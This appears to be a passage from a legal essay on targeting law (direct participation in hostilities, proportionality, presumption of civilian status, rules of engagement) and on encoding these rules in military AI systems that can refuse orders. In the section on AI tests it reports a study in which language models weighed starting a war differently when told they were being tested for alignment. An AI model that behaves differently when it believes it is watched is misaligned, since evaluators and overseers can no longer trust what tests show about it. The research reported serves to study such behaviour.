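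The dispute over time concerns the "revolving door", in which civilians who fight regularly regain protection between attacks. Boothby (2010), in *And for Such Time As*, examined the guidance's treatment of preparation, deployment and return, and objected to restoring protection in this way. Schmitt would let an enemy attack such a person until he unambiguously opts out, either by an act of withdrawal or by staying out of the fighting for an extended period. Schmitt says the former participant should bear the risk that an attacker reasonably fails to notice he has stopped, because he had no right to fight.

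Melzer answers that past attacks do not reliably predict future ones, and that soldiers cannot know whether a farmer at home intends to fight again. The state can still arrest him, or use force under the rules of law enforcement and self-defence. The treaty's wording supports Melzer's reading, because "for such time" would have little effect if a civilian lost his protection for months after one night's fighting. Schmitt's military objection is still serious, because an insurgent who plants a mine may be far away when it explodes, and his home may be the only place where soldiers can find him.

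The fiercest argument was over the guidance's ninth section, which says that the force used against a lawful human target must not exceed what is "actually necessary" for a legitimate military purpose. Melzer imagines an unarmed civilian in a restaurant who is phoning target information to an attacking air force. The civilian is probably taking a direct part in hostilities. But if the opposing army firmly controls the area, its soldiers may be able to arrest him without extra risk, and Melzer would then expect them not to kill him.

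Parks rejected this whole approach, as the Lieber Institute's *Hays Parks and Direct Participation in Hostilities* recounts. In his view, once the law makes a person targetable, it has already settled the question of military necessity. He thought police standards had influenced the section, and he drew on his knowledge of wounds and ballistics to argue that soldiers who hesitate to use overwhelming force may die. Earlier drafts had apparently relied on Article 52(2), the test for military objectives. Parks pointed out that the article applies only to objects, and the published section does not refer to it.

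Schmitt adds that no state practice supports a separate test of necessity. Melzer quoted the British military manual's definition of military necessity, but Schmitt says some of the experts who helped write that manual disagreed with how Melzer used the definition.

Melzer's position is narrower than a general duty to capture. He accepts that soldiers need not take extra risks to spare an armed enemy, and he doubts that the limit would matter much in large battles. He also reports that no expert at the meetings defended killing someone when there was manifestly no military need. The two sides would therefore reach the same result in most firefights but differ over a drone strike on an unarmed man in a city that the attacker's own police control.

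### The American and Israeli tests

Under section 5.8.3 of the US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual*, direct participation in hostilities includes, at a minimum, acts whose nature and purpose is to cause the enemy actual harm. It also includes acts that are integral to combat or that give the enemy effective and substantial help to "conduct or sustain combat operations". The assessment depends on how far the act contributes to one side's military action or harms the other, how closely it is connected to the hostilities, and how significant it is to the war effort. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) contrasts this approach with that of the Red Cross.

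Parks had used military significance as a guide in a 1999 legal memorandum. He thought that civilians who collected rubbish at a base were clearly not taking an active part, but a technician who supported a sensitive weapon system might be open to lawful attack because the work was so important. The Lieber Institute argues that this approach explains the treatment of scouts better than the guidance does. Lawyers widely agree that scouts lose protection, although many other acts must follow a scout's report before anyone is hurt. Significance is a matter of degree, though, so a rule based on it leaves nearly all of the decision to whoever sets the threshold, whereas an engineer could encode at least a crude rule about causal steps.

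The manual also differs from the guidance on membership in armed groups and on how long civilians lose protection. It allows attacks on members of hostile armed groups, whether or not they have a combat function, unless capture, wounds or a similar cause has taken them out of the fight. It expressly denies people who repeatedly take part in hostilities "revolving-door" protection, which would return each time they stopped fighting.

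In December 2006, Israel's Supreme Court ruled on the state's policy of killing members of Palestinian armed groups. The government argued that the words "for such time" were not part of customary law. The court held that they were, and interpreted them broadly. It classed members of independent Palestinian groups as civilians, but said that someone who has made a terrorist organisation his "home" and commits a chain of attacks loses protection for the whole chain, because the rest between attacks is preparation for the next one. It also said that a civilian who takes part once and then stays away regains his protection.

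The court therefore reached much the same result for committed fighters as Melzer later did, without removing them from the category of civilians. It was more restrictive on the use of force than the US manual. It held that the army may not attack a civilian taking a direct part in hostilities if it can use a less harmful means, such as arrest, though it need not do so at great risk to its soldiers. Melzer cites this ruling in support of his ninth section, but it offers limited support for a general rule, because the court drew the requirement partly from Israeli domestic law and thought it especially practical in territory that the army occupies.

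Israel's campaign to kill people involved in the massacre of 7 October 2023 has again raised the question of how long a person may be attacked after taking part in hostilities. According to Just Security, many of the attacks are almost certainly lawful, but some may be unlawful if press reports of the facts are right. Under all these readings, a member of Hamas's armed wing with a combat role may be attacked long after that day. If a man crossed the border on his own, took part and went home, the guidance would permit an attack on him only while he was taking part, whereas Schmitt would ask whether he had clearly given up fighting.

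States have taken up parts of the guidance. In 2013 Germany's federal prosecutor relied on the idea of a continuous combat function when closing an investigation into a drone strike that killed a German citizen in Pakistan. The United States uses some of the same considerations as the guidance but not its requirement that an act cause harm in a single step. The Israeli judgment came more than two years before the guidance, so any agreement between them on particular points is not adoption. Völkerrechtsblog's *A Future for International Humanitarian Law*, which defends the guidance, concedes that support is not unanimous but considers the guidance a standard courts cannot ignore.

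### Five cases

None of the five civilians below belongs to an armed group. The readings agree about the two ammunition drivers and differ over the other three.

| Civilian | Red Cross guidance | Schmitt | US manual | Israeli court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives ammunition to a firing position at the front | Direct part | Direct part | Direct part | Direct part |
| Drives ammunition from a factory to a distant port | Protected | Protected | Protected | Probably protected |
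| Makes improvised bombs in a workshop | Protected unless preparing a specific attack | Direct part in some circumstances | Direct part if close in place or time to their use | No express ruling |
| Voluntarily shields a military objective | Direct part only if physically in the way | Direct part | Depends on the facts | Direct part |
| Reports enemy movements through a phone app | Direct part if the report serves a specific attack | Direct part | Direct part if the information is of immediate use in combat | Direct part |

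The driver at the front is supplying weapons that soldiers are about to fire. The distant driver's cargo may go into a storehouse, and nobody yet knows where or when it will be used. His truck is still a military objective, so an attacker may destroy it but must count his probable death as civilian harm. The Israeli court spoke of driving ammunition to the place from which fighters will use it, and a port does not fit that description. Software that tracked only the cargo would treat the two drivers alike, so it would also need the destination to apply any of these readings.

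The experts could not agree on whether a bomb maker may be attacked. The guidance compares him with a worker in a munitions factory, who everyone agreed was protected, and says that planting and detonating the bomb causes harm directly while assembling and storing it does not. Schmitt compares him with a lookout, because both may not know which attack their work will serve, but fighters will probably use it soon and nearby. This comparison fits a workshop that supplies a local group every week better than one that stockpiles bombs for a future war, and Schmitt accepts that the answer depends on the circumstances. The Israeli court included people who operate or service fighters' weapons among those who may be attacked, however far they are from the battlefield, which might cover a bomb maker.

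Under the guidance, whether voluntary human shields may be attacked depends on the attacker's weapon. People who stand on a bridge to stop advancing infantry are a physical obstacle, so they may be taking a direct part in hostilities. The same people cannot physically stop an air strike, and can only make it unlawful by raising the expected civilian deaths to an excessive level. Melzer reasons that their presence can create this legal obstacle only if they are still protected as civilians.

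Schmitt objects that a legal obstacle can defeat an attack more completely than a physical one, which soldiers might remove. He says that those who share his view want to leave the shields' deaths out of the proportionality assessment, not to shoot them. But a reading that excludes those deaths also makes the shields lawful targets in their own right, and his assurance that commanders would not waste force on them relies on military doctrine, not on law. The Israeli court counted voluntary shields as direct participants and coerced shields as victims.

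The phone user most resembles Melzer's caller in the restaurant. If the app sends a tank's position to a gun crew waiting to fire, the report is an integral part of a specific attack. If it adds one sighting to a map that analysts will study next week, the guidance weighs against counting the report as direct participation, and the US manual's requirement of immediate use in combat probably does too. The Israeli court's wording is broader and includes civilians who collect intelligence on the army.

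The guidance also limits how long the phone user can be a target. Melzer says that when an act requires no travel, participation covers only its immediate execution and the preparations integral to it. Someone who reports a tank and puts the phone away may therefore lose protection for less than a minute, and an attacker could hardly ever strike in that time. On Schmitt's reading, a person who reports every day remains a target between reports. A refusing system that received the user's location ten minutes after a report would have to decline the strike under Melzer's reading, but not necessarily under Schmitt's.

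### The Office of Legal Counsel's sentence

The US Justice Department has since used a much wider formula than any of these. Its Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch treats as binding, wrote a memorandum justifying the use of force to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In a passage on American strikes against boats allegedly carrying drugs, the office said that the law of armed conflict permits the death of civilians who take a direct part in hostilities "such as by assisting in war-sustaining activities". Just Security, which published a critique that Schmitt co-wrote, reports that the memorandum cited no authority for the claim.

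The critics see no armed conflict between the United States and the cartels, so they deny that humanitarian law governs the boat strikes. Just Security's earlier analysis of the strikes argues that human rights law applies instead and allows lethal force only to protect life. The critics also say the sentence would misstate the law even if there were an armed conflict.

Their main argument rests on the US manual. Under the manual, supplying ammunition is direct participation only when it happens close to where or when the ammunition is used. Working in a munitions factory away from military operations does not count, nor do citizens' general contributions to their state's war effort. A person who only helps the enemy earn money is further from the fighting than a munitions worker, so he must keep his protection too. The guidance supports the same conclusion more directly, because it explicitly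 excludes war-sustaining activities from direct participation.

The manual refers to helping an adversary to "conduct or sustain combat operations", which is narrower than helping it to sustain a war, so the phrase gives the sentence little support. Someone who brings fuel to tanks during a battle helps to sustain combat operations, while someone who sells oil abroad helps, at most, to sustain the war. A wider interpretation would also make it hard to explain why the manual excludes factory workers. The memorandum might instead have borrowed the American doctrine on war-sustaining objects, but that doctrine is an interpretation of Article 52, which does not apply to people.

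American practice against Islamic State also counts against the sentence. Just Security argues that the law would not have required the leaflets that warned the group's tanker drivers if the drivers had been taking a direct part in hostilities. The leaflets are weak evidence on their own, since a commander may warn people for policy reasons. The Defense Department's legal conclusion that the drivers were civilians is better evidence, because its lawyers reached it despite outside political pressure.

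The critique carries more weight because Schmitt signed it. He withdrew from the Red Cross project because he thought the guidance protected too many people, yet he regards this sentence as plainly wrong. He and his co-author asked the administration to say whether the State and Defense departments had approved the sentence and whether it marked a change in the American position. They also warned that adversaries could use it against the United States, whose forces depend on many civilian contractors.

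In the oil terminal variant where the army receives no fuel, the twelve night workers help a state at war earn export revenue. They remain civilians under the guidance, the US manual and Schmitt's reading, even if the terminal is a lawful target, so a planner must count their expected deaths. If the terminal's revenue sustained the war and a refusing system took the Office of Legal Counsel's sentence as its rule, the planner could leave all twelve out of the count of expected civilian deaths and could also order a strike on the workers themselves.

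## How much civilian harm is acceptable, and what to do in doubt

The twelve night workers at the oil terminal are civilians under the Red Cross guidance, the US manual and Schmitt's reading, so an attacker must weigh their expected deaths against the military advantage. Article 51(5)(b) forbids the attack if the harm would be excessive. But two lawyers who agree on every fact about the terminal can still disagree about whether twelve deaths are too many.

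### What the rule compares

One side of the comparison is a forecast of civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects. Before anyone can weigh twelve deaths at the terminal, someone has to find out who works there at night. The United States has cut its capacity for this work. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had cut key staff, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. A month later, *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reported that US forces had killed hundreds of noncombatants since the cuts, and that the backlash might restore part of the programme.

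Attackers must weigh civilian harm against the military advantage, which must be "concrete and direct". According to the Red Cross's commentary on the Protocol, this means the gain must be substantial and follow fairly soon, and attackers should disregard gains that would appear only in the long term. On that reading, lost export taxes that might weaken an army after many months would add little to the case for striking the terminal, even for a lawyer who accepts that revenue can make it a target.

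The aims of the war do not belong in the comparison of civilian harm with military advantage. JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL’s Proportionality Rule* (2025) discusses the argument that humanitarian law tolerates higher civilian casualties when Israel's survival is at stake. But the law restricts the means of warfare whatever the cause, as The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law explains. If planners could count the nation's survival as the advantage gained from every air strike, no strike would look excessive. The argument may come partly from a different rule, under which a state acting in self-defence must keep its overall use of force proportionate. Articles of War's *Parsing Proportionality* warns that lawyers make mistakes when they carry the concept from one body of law into another.

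"Excessive" is the hardest word to apply, because civilian lives and military gains have no common unit. In 2000 the committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would give the two the same relative weight. It proposed the judgement of a "reasonable military commander" as the standard, which rules out absurd answers but leaves a range of reasonable ones.

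To punish someone for an attack, the International Criminal Court's statute requires civilian harm that is "clearly" excessive in relation to the "overall" advantage, which is a higher threshold than the Protocol's. A system that used this definition to decide which attacks to refuse would allow some that the Protocol forbids.

### Choices the wording leaves open

Suppose an army bombs a bridge far from its intended landing beach to mislead the enemy. The raid gains almost nothing on its own, so even five civilian deaths might be excessive. If the planner counts its contribution to the landing, the same five deaths may be acceptable. Australia, Belgium, Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom declared that they would count the advantage from the attack as a whole. The Red Cross answers that an attack is a finite event, not an entire war. To be consistent, a planner who counts the advantage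 from every part of the operation must also count the civilian harm from every part. Lubell and Cohen's *Strategic Proportionality* (2020) addresses the separate question of limits on force across a whole conflict.

The US manual and Australia's declaration both count the safety of the attacker's own soldiers as an advantage. In Israel, the philosopher Asa Kasher and the general Amos Yadlin argued that a state may put its soldiers' safety ahead of that of civilians outside its control. Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer replied that soldiers owe civilians the same care whatever their nationality.

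Training can change how officers strike this balance. ICRC's *Can IHL training influence military conduct in war* (2024) describes a survey of 1,126 US Army officer trainees, who were given dilemmas that set military advantage, their unit's safety and civilian protection against one another. Trainees with more instruction in humanitarian law emphasized protecting civilians more. The dilemmas were hypothetical and the trainees had yet to command in war, but their answers suggest that officers of the same army, under the same manual, may weigh civilian lives differently depending on their training.

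Besides the dispute over lost electricity, there is a choice about how far ahead to count civilian harm. A strike that breaks a sewage works, for example, may cause disease weeks later. The words "concrete and direct" qualify the advantage and not the harm, so the text gives no reason to exclude harm that appears after the attack. But an attacker can count only the harm he can foresee, and the US manual leaves out harm that is too remote. Civilians fare worst when long-term advantage is counted but only immediate harm is.

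### Asking experts for a number

*Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people who know the rule apply it the same way. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the study surveyed 289 academics from 11 countries who specialised in the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens. Participants read two military scenarios and answered questions about how much civilian harm would be legitimate in each.

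The researchers examined whether the answers converged, responded to relevant facts and resisted bias. Unlike the lay participants, the academics and officers responded well to relevant facts, and they understood the principle in the abstract. But neither group came reasonably close to agreement. The Israel Democracy Institute adds that Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers did, and that the level of agreement among Americans differed greatly from that among non-Americans.

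One can write the proportionality rule as a ban on any attack for which H > k × A, where H is the expected harm, A the anticipated advantage and k the exchange rate between them. The researchers had hoped the experts would reveal k, which one of the researchers, Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, described as a coefficient that nobody can supply. Two experts can both accept more deaths for a more valuable target, as the formula allows, and still use very different values of k. Article 51 gives no value for k and no unit for A, so an engineer who enters either is choosing a reading of the law.

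Written scenarios probably exaggerate the disagreement. A commander has intelligence reports, a staff and a lawyer, and officers who serve together may come to share a sense of what is excessive. People who disagree about the exact number may still agree about extreme cases, such as killing a thousand civilians to destroy one empty truck. Even so, the result is strong evidence against treating any single figure as the law's own answer.

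Amichai Cohen, a law scholar at the institute, concludes that proportionality should focus on the process before an attack and the investigation after it. A military AI system could enforce part of that, for example by refusing to proceed until planners have estimated the harm and considered a different weapon or time. *In Bello Proportionality*, a follow-up by three of the researchers, instead proposes virtue ethics, which focuses on the decision-maker's character. That may help educate officers, but it would be far harder to encode.

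### What tests of AI models measure

Language models can recognize the wording of the rule. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from US military doctrine, and the best averaged about 95%. One question describes a target whose destruction would probably kill 15 civilians and bring a significant advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the attackers take feasible precautions. A model can choose this answer without deciding whether 15 deaths are excessive. The researchers also removed questions on which their reviewers disagreed, which makes sense in a test of doctrine but excludes the contested cases.

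*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real decisions by testing nine models on 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, with complications such as human shields and dual-use infrastructure. The best closed-source models generally complied with the law, but small models suited to field equipment had violation rates approaching 70%. Two legal experts annotated each scenario. Because experts disagree widely about proportionality, some recorded violations may be differences of opinion between the model and the annotators.

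The choice of model can change how much civilian harm a system accepts. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. It used past attacks to assign casualty values to civilian and dual-use targets, such as 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital. The strikes Gemini chose averaged 17.6 expected deaths, compared with 28.4 for Llama. Newer models have since overtaken all three, and they were not asked to weigh a stated harm against a stated advantage. Still, the results show how an army could alter its tolerance for civilian deaths by replacing one model with another, without changing any encoded rule.

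Consistent answers from models can also mislead. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compares people and models on 25 questions about what is legally reasonable, none of them about war. On many questions, people's answers varied widely while the models' answers clustered tightly. If the same holds for proportionality, an officer who consulted several models might get nearly the same number from each and mistake that agreement for a settled view.

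A model may also weigh civilian deaths differently in a test than in use. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models whether to start a war, which is a different decision from whether to launch a strike. In half the trials, he added a sentence telling them they were being tested for alignment with human values. Their average willingness to start a war was 13 points lower in those trials, on a 100-point scale. Civilian casualties were the most influential factor for 12 models, compared with three without the added sentence, mainly because the chance of success mattered less.

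### Casualty limits

Armed forces have long used numbers to control such decisions. American planners estimate how many civilians a strike will kill and compare the estimate with a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value". If the estimate is higher, the commander must seek approval from a higher authority. Drinkall cites research by Gregory McNeal, who reconstructed the system from leaked documents and testimony. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq the value was 30, and strikes above it needed the approval of the defence secretary or the president. In Afghanistan in 2008 it was reportedly 35 for urban strikes.

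The value is a threshold for approval, or sometimes a cap that commanders set as policy. It cannot be the legal test because it ignores military advantage. A value of 30 applies equally to an army headquarters and a single mortar. It also counts only deaths, while Article 51 includes injuries and damage. The value changed between Iraq and Afghanistan even though the rule of proportionality stayed the same.

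In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, based on interviews with intelligence officers, that the Israeli army in Gaza had allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter marked by an AI system, and more than 100 for some senior commanders. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians per strike. The Israeli military says it assesses each strike individually and does not attack when it expects excessive harm.

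A limit on civilian harm that rises with a fighter's rank takes some account of military advantage, but it treats every junior fighter alike, whether he is about to launch a rocket or asleep at home with no current task. If officers treated a limit of 20 as permission to strike, they would skip the judgement that the law requires of them in each case.

Casualty totals for a whole campaign cannot replace a judgement about each attack. An Israeli spokesman called a ratio of two civilians killed for each fighter "tremendously positive", according to JURIST. But legality depends on the specific attack and on what decision-makers could reasonably know at the time, as Articles of War's *What Aggregate Civilian-Combatant Ratios Tell Us, And What They Don’t* (2026) points out. A campaign's ratio therefore cannot prove that any given strike was lawful or unlawful.

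Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?*, argues that relying too heavily on computational models may displace the contextual judgement that proportionality needs and make civilian harm seem normal. HCSS's *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025) also describes numeric thresholds replacing complex legal and ethical judgements. The danger is real when officers treat a number as settling whether a strike is acceptable. A low threshold can have the opposite effect, because it requires a more senior officer to review strikes that a junior one would otherwise approve alone.

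### Twelve workers and three limits

Suppose planners expect a night attack on the terminal to kill all twelve workers.

| Limit | If it triggers higher approval | If it is an absolute cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A senior commander must decide | No attack |
| 10 | A senior commander must decide | No attack |
| 20 | The local commander may decide | The attack may proceed if it is otherwise lawful |

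The table shows who decides, or whether policy stops the attack. Whether twelve deaths are excessive depends on what the army would lose. If its depots are full and it can replace the fuel within a day, twelve deaths are probably excessive, even though the attack is under the limit of 20. If the depots are almost empty just before an offensive, the attack may be lawful even though it exceeds the limit of 10. In the variant where the army receives no oil, the limits matter only to a planner who reads the law as making the terminal a military objective.

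The result also depends on how the planner counts. If he expects half the workers to survive with injuries, his estimate drops to six deaths, which falls within a limit of 10 even though Article 51 also covers injuries. If he divides the operation into two strikes with six expected deaths each, both fall within the limit, though the whole attack would exceed it. Deaths caused by a blackout in the city could push the total above 20 if he counts them. An encoded limit therefore needs a definition of "attack" and a rule about later deaths.

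### When the facts are in doubt

All these calculations depend on the attacker knowing who is a civilian and what the terminal does. Under Article 50, an attacker in doubt must treat a person as a civilian. Article 52 has a narrower presumption for objects, which covers only those normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, when the attacker is unsure whether the enemy is using them for military action.

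Neither article says how much doubt triggers the presumption. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol, it declared that the presumption for persons applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information, and that the presumption does not override the commander's duty to protect his troops. A system that follows the British reading could therefore attack in some cases where a system that presumed civilian status on any doubt would refuse.

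The US Department of Defense used to reject the presumption of civilian status. The 2016 edition of its *Law of War Manual* denied that customary law contained one, according to Articles of War's *Redefining Doubt*. The older text warned that a presumption could increase the risk to civilians and undermine respect for the law, according to Articles of War's *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer*. One reason for this fear is that fighters gain more from posing as civilians when their enemy must treat them as civilians when in doubt.

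On 31 July 2023 the US Department of Defense reversed its position in section 5.4.3.2 of its Law of War Manual, which now instructs commanders to presume that persons and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates they are military objectives. Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* reproduces the announcement, which also introduced a section on feasible precautions to verify targets. The department does not appear to have revised the presumption since.

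The change may be smaller than it looks. Lawfare reports the argument that the 2016 text already all but stated the presumption, since it allowed attacks only on military objectives. However, a deskbook from the Army's legal school said explicitly that the United States did not apply the presumption to objects as a matter of law. *Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack*, published in Articles of War, notes that the 2023 manual also lets commanders attack despite some doubt. It argues that a duty to identify the target as a military objective existed all along, and that the real difficulty is knowing when uncertainty makes an attack indiscriminate.

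Military lawyers objected because some doubt almost always remains in targeting, and the new text does not say how much certainty overcomes the presumption. Articles of War's *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status* reports that every practitioner its author had spoken to disliked the change. *DoD’s law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) goes further and argues that the presumption could endanger civilians and warfighters alike.

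Some psychological evidence supports a presumption of civilian status. In five studies, Danielson et al. (2024) found that people tend to assume that unknown bystanders in a combat zone are enemies, which makes them worry less about collateral damage. If soldiers share that tendency, they will not be neutral when their manual lacks a presumption. Telling them to presume that an unknown person is a civilian would at least work against the error.

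Software makes the lack of a standard for doubt harder to avoid. Suppose a targeting program gives a 70% probability that a man on a roof is a fighter. A commander who thinks 70% "indicates" a military objective could approve the strike under the American text, but a lawyer who reads Article 50 strictly would say that a 30% chance of killing a civilian plainly counts as doubt. A single fixed percentage would also suit some attackers better than others, because the law judges people on the information reasonably available to them. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* infers from this that an infantryman who can see an enemy's wounds up close must recognise more than a pilot can.

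At the oil terminal, the planner may not know whether the army receives a tenth of the oil or none. Under Article 52, if the terminal normally serves civilian purposes, he would have to presume that it is not supplying the army until he learns otherwise. Under the 2023 manual, he would also begin by presuming that the terminal is protected, but an intercepted delivery order might be enough to rebut that presumption. If he accepts that export revenue alone can justify the attack, the army's share may not matter, because he could consider the terminal a military objective either way.

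## Rules of engagement as a stricter layer of policy

Rules of engagement are orders that tell armed forces when and how they may use force. They can be stricter than humanitarian law but never looser. For example, a government may forbid an attack on an oil terminal that a commander's lawyers have approved, because it wants the terminal working after the war or fears that an oil spill will anger a neutral neighbour.

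### Law, policy and the needs of the mission

Most countries keep their rules of engagement secret, so the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) provides sample rules that any country could use without revealing its own. NATO shares its manual, MC 362-1, only with members and partner countries, according to Wikipedia's *Rules of engagement*. NATO's public glossary describes rules of engagement as directives on the circumstances and limits under which forces will start or continue combat.

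Cole and colleagues trace rules of engagement to humanitarian law, political guidance and the tactical needs of the mission. The law forbids shooting a soldier who surrenders. A government may decide, as policy, to accept fewer civilian deaths than the law allows. A commander may forbid his aircraft to bomb a bridge because his tanks must cross it next week.

Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth’s War with the Rules of Engagement* calls international law an "invariant baseline" for these choices. No commander can lower that baseline, but governments that read Article 52 differently set it at different levels.

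The finished rules often don't show which source each part came from. Carswell finds that humanitarian law is hard to translate into coherent rules of engagement. For example, according to Cole and colleagues, countries generally treat "hostile intent", the threat of an imminent attack, as grounds for self-defence, but some treat it as part of the rules for accomplishing the mission. Soldiers from two countries could therefore have identically worded rules with different legal bases.

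### How the rules reach a soldier

American rules start from a standing set that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff first issued in 1994 and last updated in 2005. The released parts of the 2005 version, *Standing Rules of Engagement/Standing Rules for the Use of Force*, give general guidance for operations worldwide. As Just Security describes the process, each theatre command, such as Central Command in the Middle East, adapts them to a particular operation. Military lawyers and planners draft the text together, and the commander approves it. Subordinate commanders then adapt the rules again, at as many as nine levels, always within the rules of the level above, and soldiers receive them on a pocket-sized card.

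A commander who needs more freedom has to request it, which in the US system means asking for "supplemental measures", such as permission to use a weapon that a higher headquarters has withheld. The Sanremo handbook has standard message forms for the request, the authorisation and the order that puts the new rule into effect. A senior commander can also retain a rule, which means subordinates may use it only with his approval, which he may limit to a single case or a set period. Commanders may tighten the rules they receive but not exceed them.

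A system that can refuse would also need a default for actions the rules do not mention. Under the Sanremo method, a commander has no authority to take such actions except in self-defence. US doctrine generally lets a commander use any lawful weapon or tactic that no higher authority has restricted. If a campaign's rules did not mention naval mines, a system built on the Sanremo method would refuse to plan a minefield off the oil terminal, while one built on the American method would plan it if the minefield was lawful.

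### Two policies stricter than the law

In July 2009 Stanley McChrystal, the American general commanding NATO's force in Afghanistan, issued a tactical directive that allowed troops to call in air strikes and artillery fire on Afghan homes only under narrow conditions, which he kept secret. Troops could still defend themselves when they had no other option. He also told them not to fire on mosques except in self-defence.

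The law of targeting can permit an air strike on a house from which insurgents are shooting, even with a family inside. McChrystal wanted troops to hold back in many such cases because he thought civilian deaths turned Afghans against the coalition. The UN attributed 596 civilian deaths in 2009 to Afghan government and international forces, down from 828 in 2008. His directive was in force for only half of 2009, so it cannot explain the whole fall.

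Some soldiers complained that the directive put them in danger. McChrystal's successor, David Petraeus, revised it in August 2010 and barred subordinate commanders from tightening it without his approval. Normally, any commander may add restrictions.

President Obama's guidance of May 2013 governed strikes on terrorist suspects outside areas of active hostilities, in places such as Yemen and Somalia. It required near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not injure or kill any non-combatant. The target had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans, and capture had to be infeasible. These conditions were much stricter than the law of targeting, but the guidance preserved the president's power to approve lawful strikes that did not meet them.

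Trump loosened these limits in 2017 and Biden tightened them again in 2022, without any change in the treaties. The new wording did not necessarily change what forces did. Just Security's *What the White House Use of Force Policy Means for the War* expected Biden's policy to make little difference to operations in Somalia.

### The loosening since 2025

In February 2025 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, signed a directive that gave commanders more freedom to order air strikes and raids outside conventional battlefields. It widened the range of people they could target, according to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*. Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (2025) cites an official who said military leaders blamed the Biden White House's involvement for slow responses to fleeting targets. The Washington Examiner's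 *Trump eases requirements on military raids and airstrikes* (2025) quotes a White House spokesman who likewise blamed "Biden-era bureaucracy".

The complaint about speed has some basis. CBS News cites a leaked study of drone strikes in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012, when seven decision-makers, including the president, had to approve each strike and a single objection could stop it. But a senior defence official told CBS News that the faster process also increased the risk of flawed decisions and civilian deaths.

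On 30 September 2025, Hegseth promised the country's generals and admirals an end to "politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement" and said that authority for warfighters was all he had wanted as a platoon leader (transcript in Air & Space Forces Magazine, *READ*). *Hegseth's 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026) recounts that he promised "no stupid rules of engagement" at a briefing on the Iran war on 2 March 2026. Days later, he associated restrictive rules with the vague objectives of past wars, according to Caldwell's *Hegseth* (2026).

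None of this is a claim that American forces may ignore humanitarian law. When a reporter asked Hegseth on 4 March about a strike on a girls' school in Iran, he replied that the United States never targets civilian targets and was investigating, according to the transcript in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026).

The rules for the Iran war are secret, so outsiders cannot compare them with earlier ones. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the administration lowered the level of approval required for lethal force and broadened the categories of targets. She drew on interviews with more than a dozen current and former national security personnel. Neither change is unlawful in itself. Humanitarian law does not require a particular rank to approve a strike, and a broad category is lawful if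 everything in it is a lawful target.

Just Security argues that Hegseth sees rules of engagement as a junior officer does, as a list of things soldiers may not do. Senior commanders also use them to keep the use of force in line with strategy and to preserve the operation's legitimacy. Human Rights Watch (2026) discusses his remarks alongside the removal of senior military lawyers and of teams that worked to limit civilian harm. It says it will try to assess whether these steps unlawfully increased the risk to civilians, but it does not allege that they broke the law.

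The armed forces show signs of unease too. In June 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, sent his commanders a memo on the duty to protect civilians. Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM commanders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026) reports that his spokesman called it a "general reminder".

The effect of the looser rules on civilians is hard to measure. The Pentagon has acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, not counting the boat strikes, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Nobody can say how many of those deaths resulted from the change without knowing which of the attacks the earlier rules would have stopped.

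### A label for each encoded rule

An officer who hears "no stupid rules of engagement" should know that he still may not kill prisoners. Software does not include that prohibition unless its designers add it. Suppose engineers load a campaign's rules of engagement as a single file into a system that can refuse orders, and headquarters then tells them to remove all restrictions on oil targets. Because the file contains both policy limits and parts of humanitarian law, deleting it could also remove the ban on excessive civilian harm.

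A government can lift its own policy overnight, but not its legal obligations. A state that leaves Additional Protocol I must give a year's notice, and if it is at war when the year ends, it remains bound until the conflict is over. Customary law still binds it after that.

Breaking the rules of engagement also has different consequences from breaking the law. A pilot in Afghanistan in 2009 who bombed a mosque that insurgents were using as an ammunition store would have committed no war crime if the attack met every legal test, but he might have disobeyed McChrystal's directive and could have faced discipline. Following the rules of engagement exactly would not excuse an attack that the law forbids.

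A system that refuses a request and presents policy as law misleads its user. Suppose it tells a planner that attacking the terminal is unlawful, when the attack only exceeds a policy limit of ten expected deaths. He may abandon the plan without asking the senior commander who could approve it. If he later discovers the error, he may also distrust the system when it correctly warns him that an attack is illegal. Presenting law as policy is more dangerous, because a system that treats proportionality as policy will drop the rule when someone with authority over policy tells it to.

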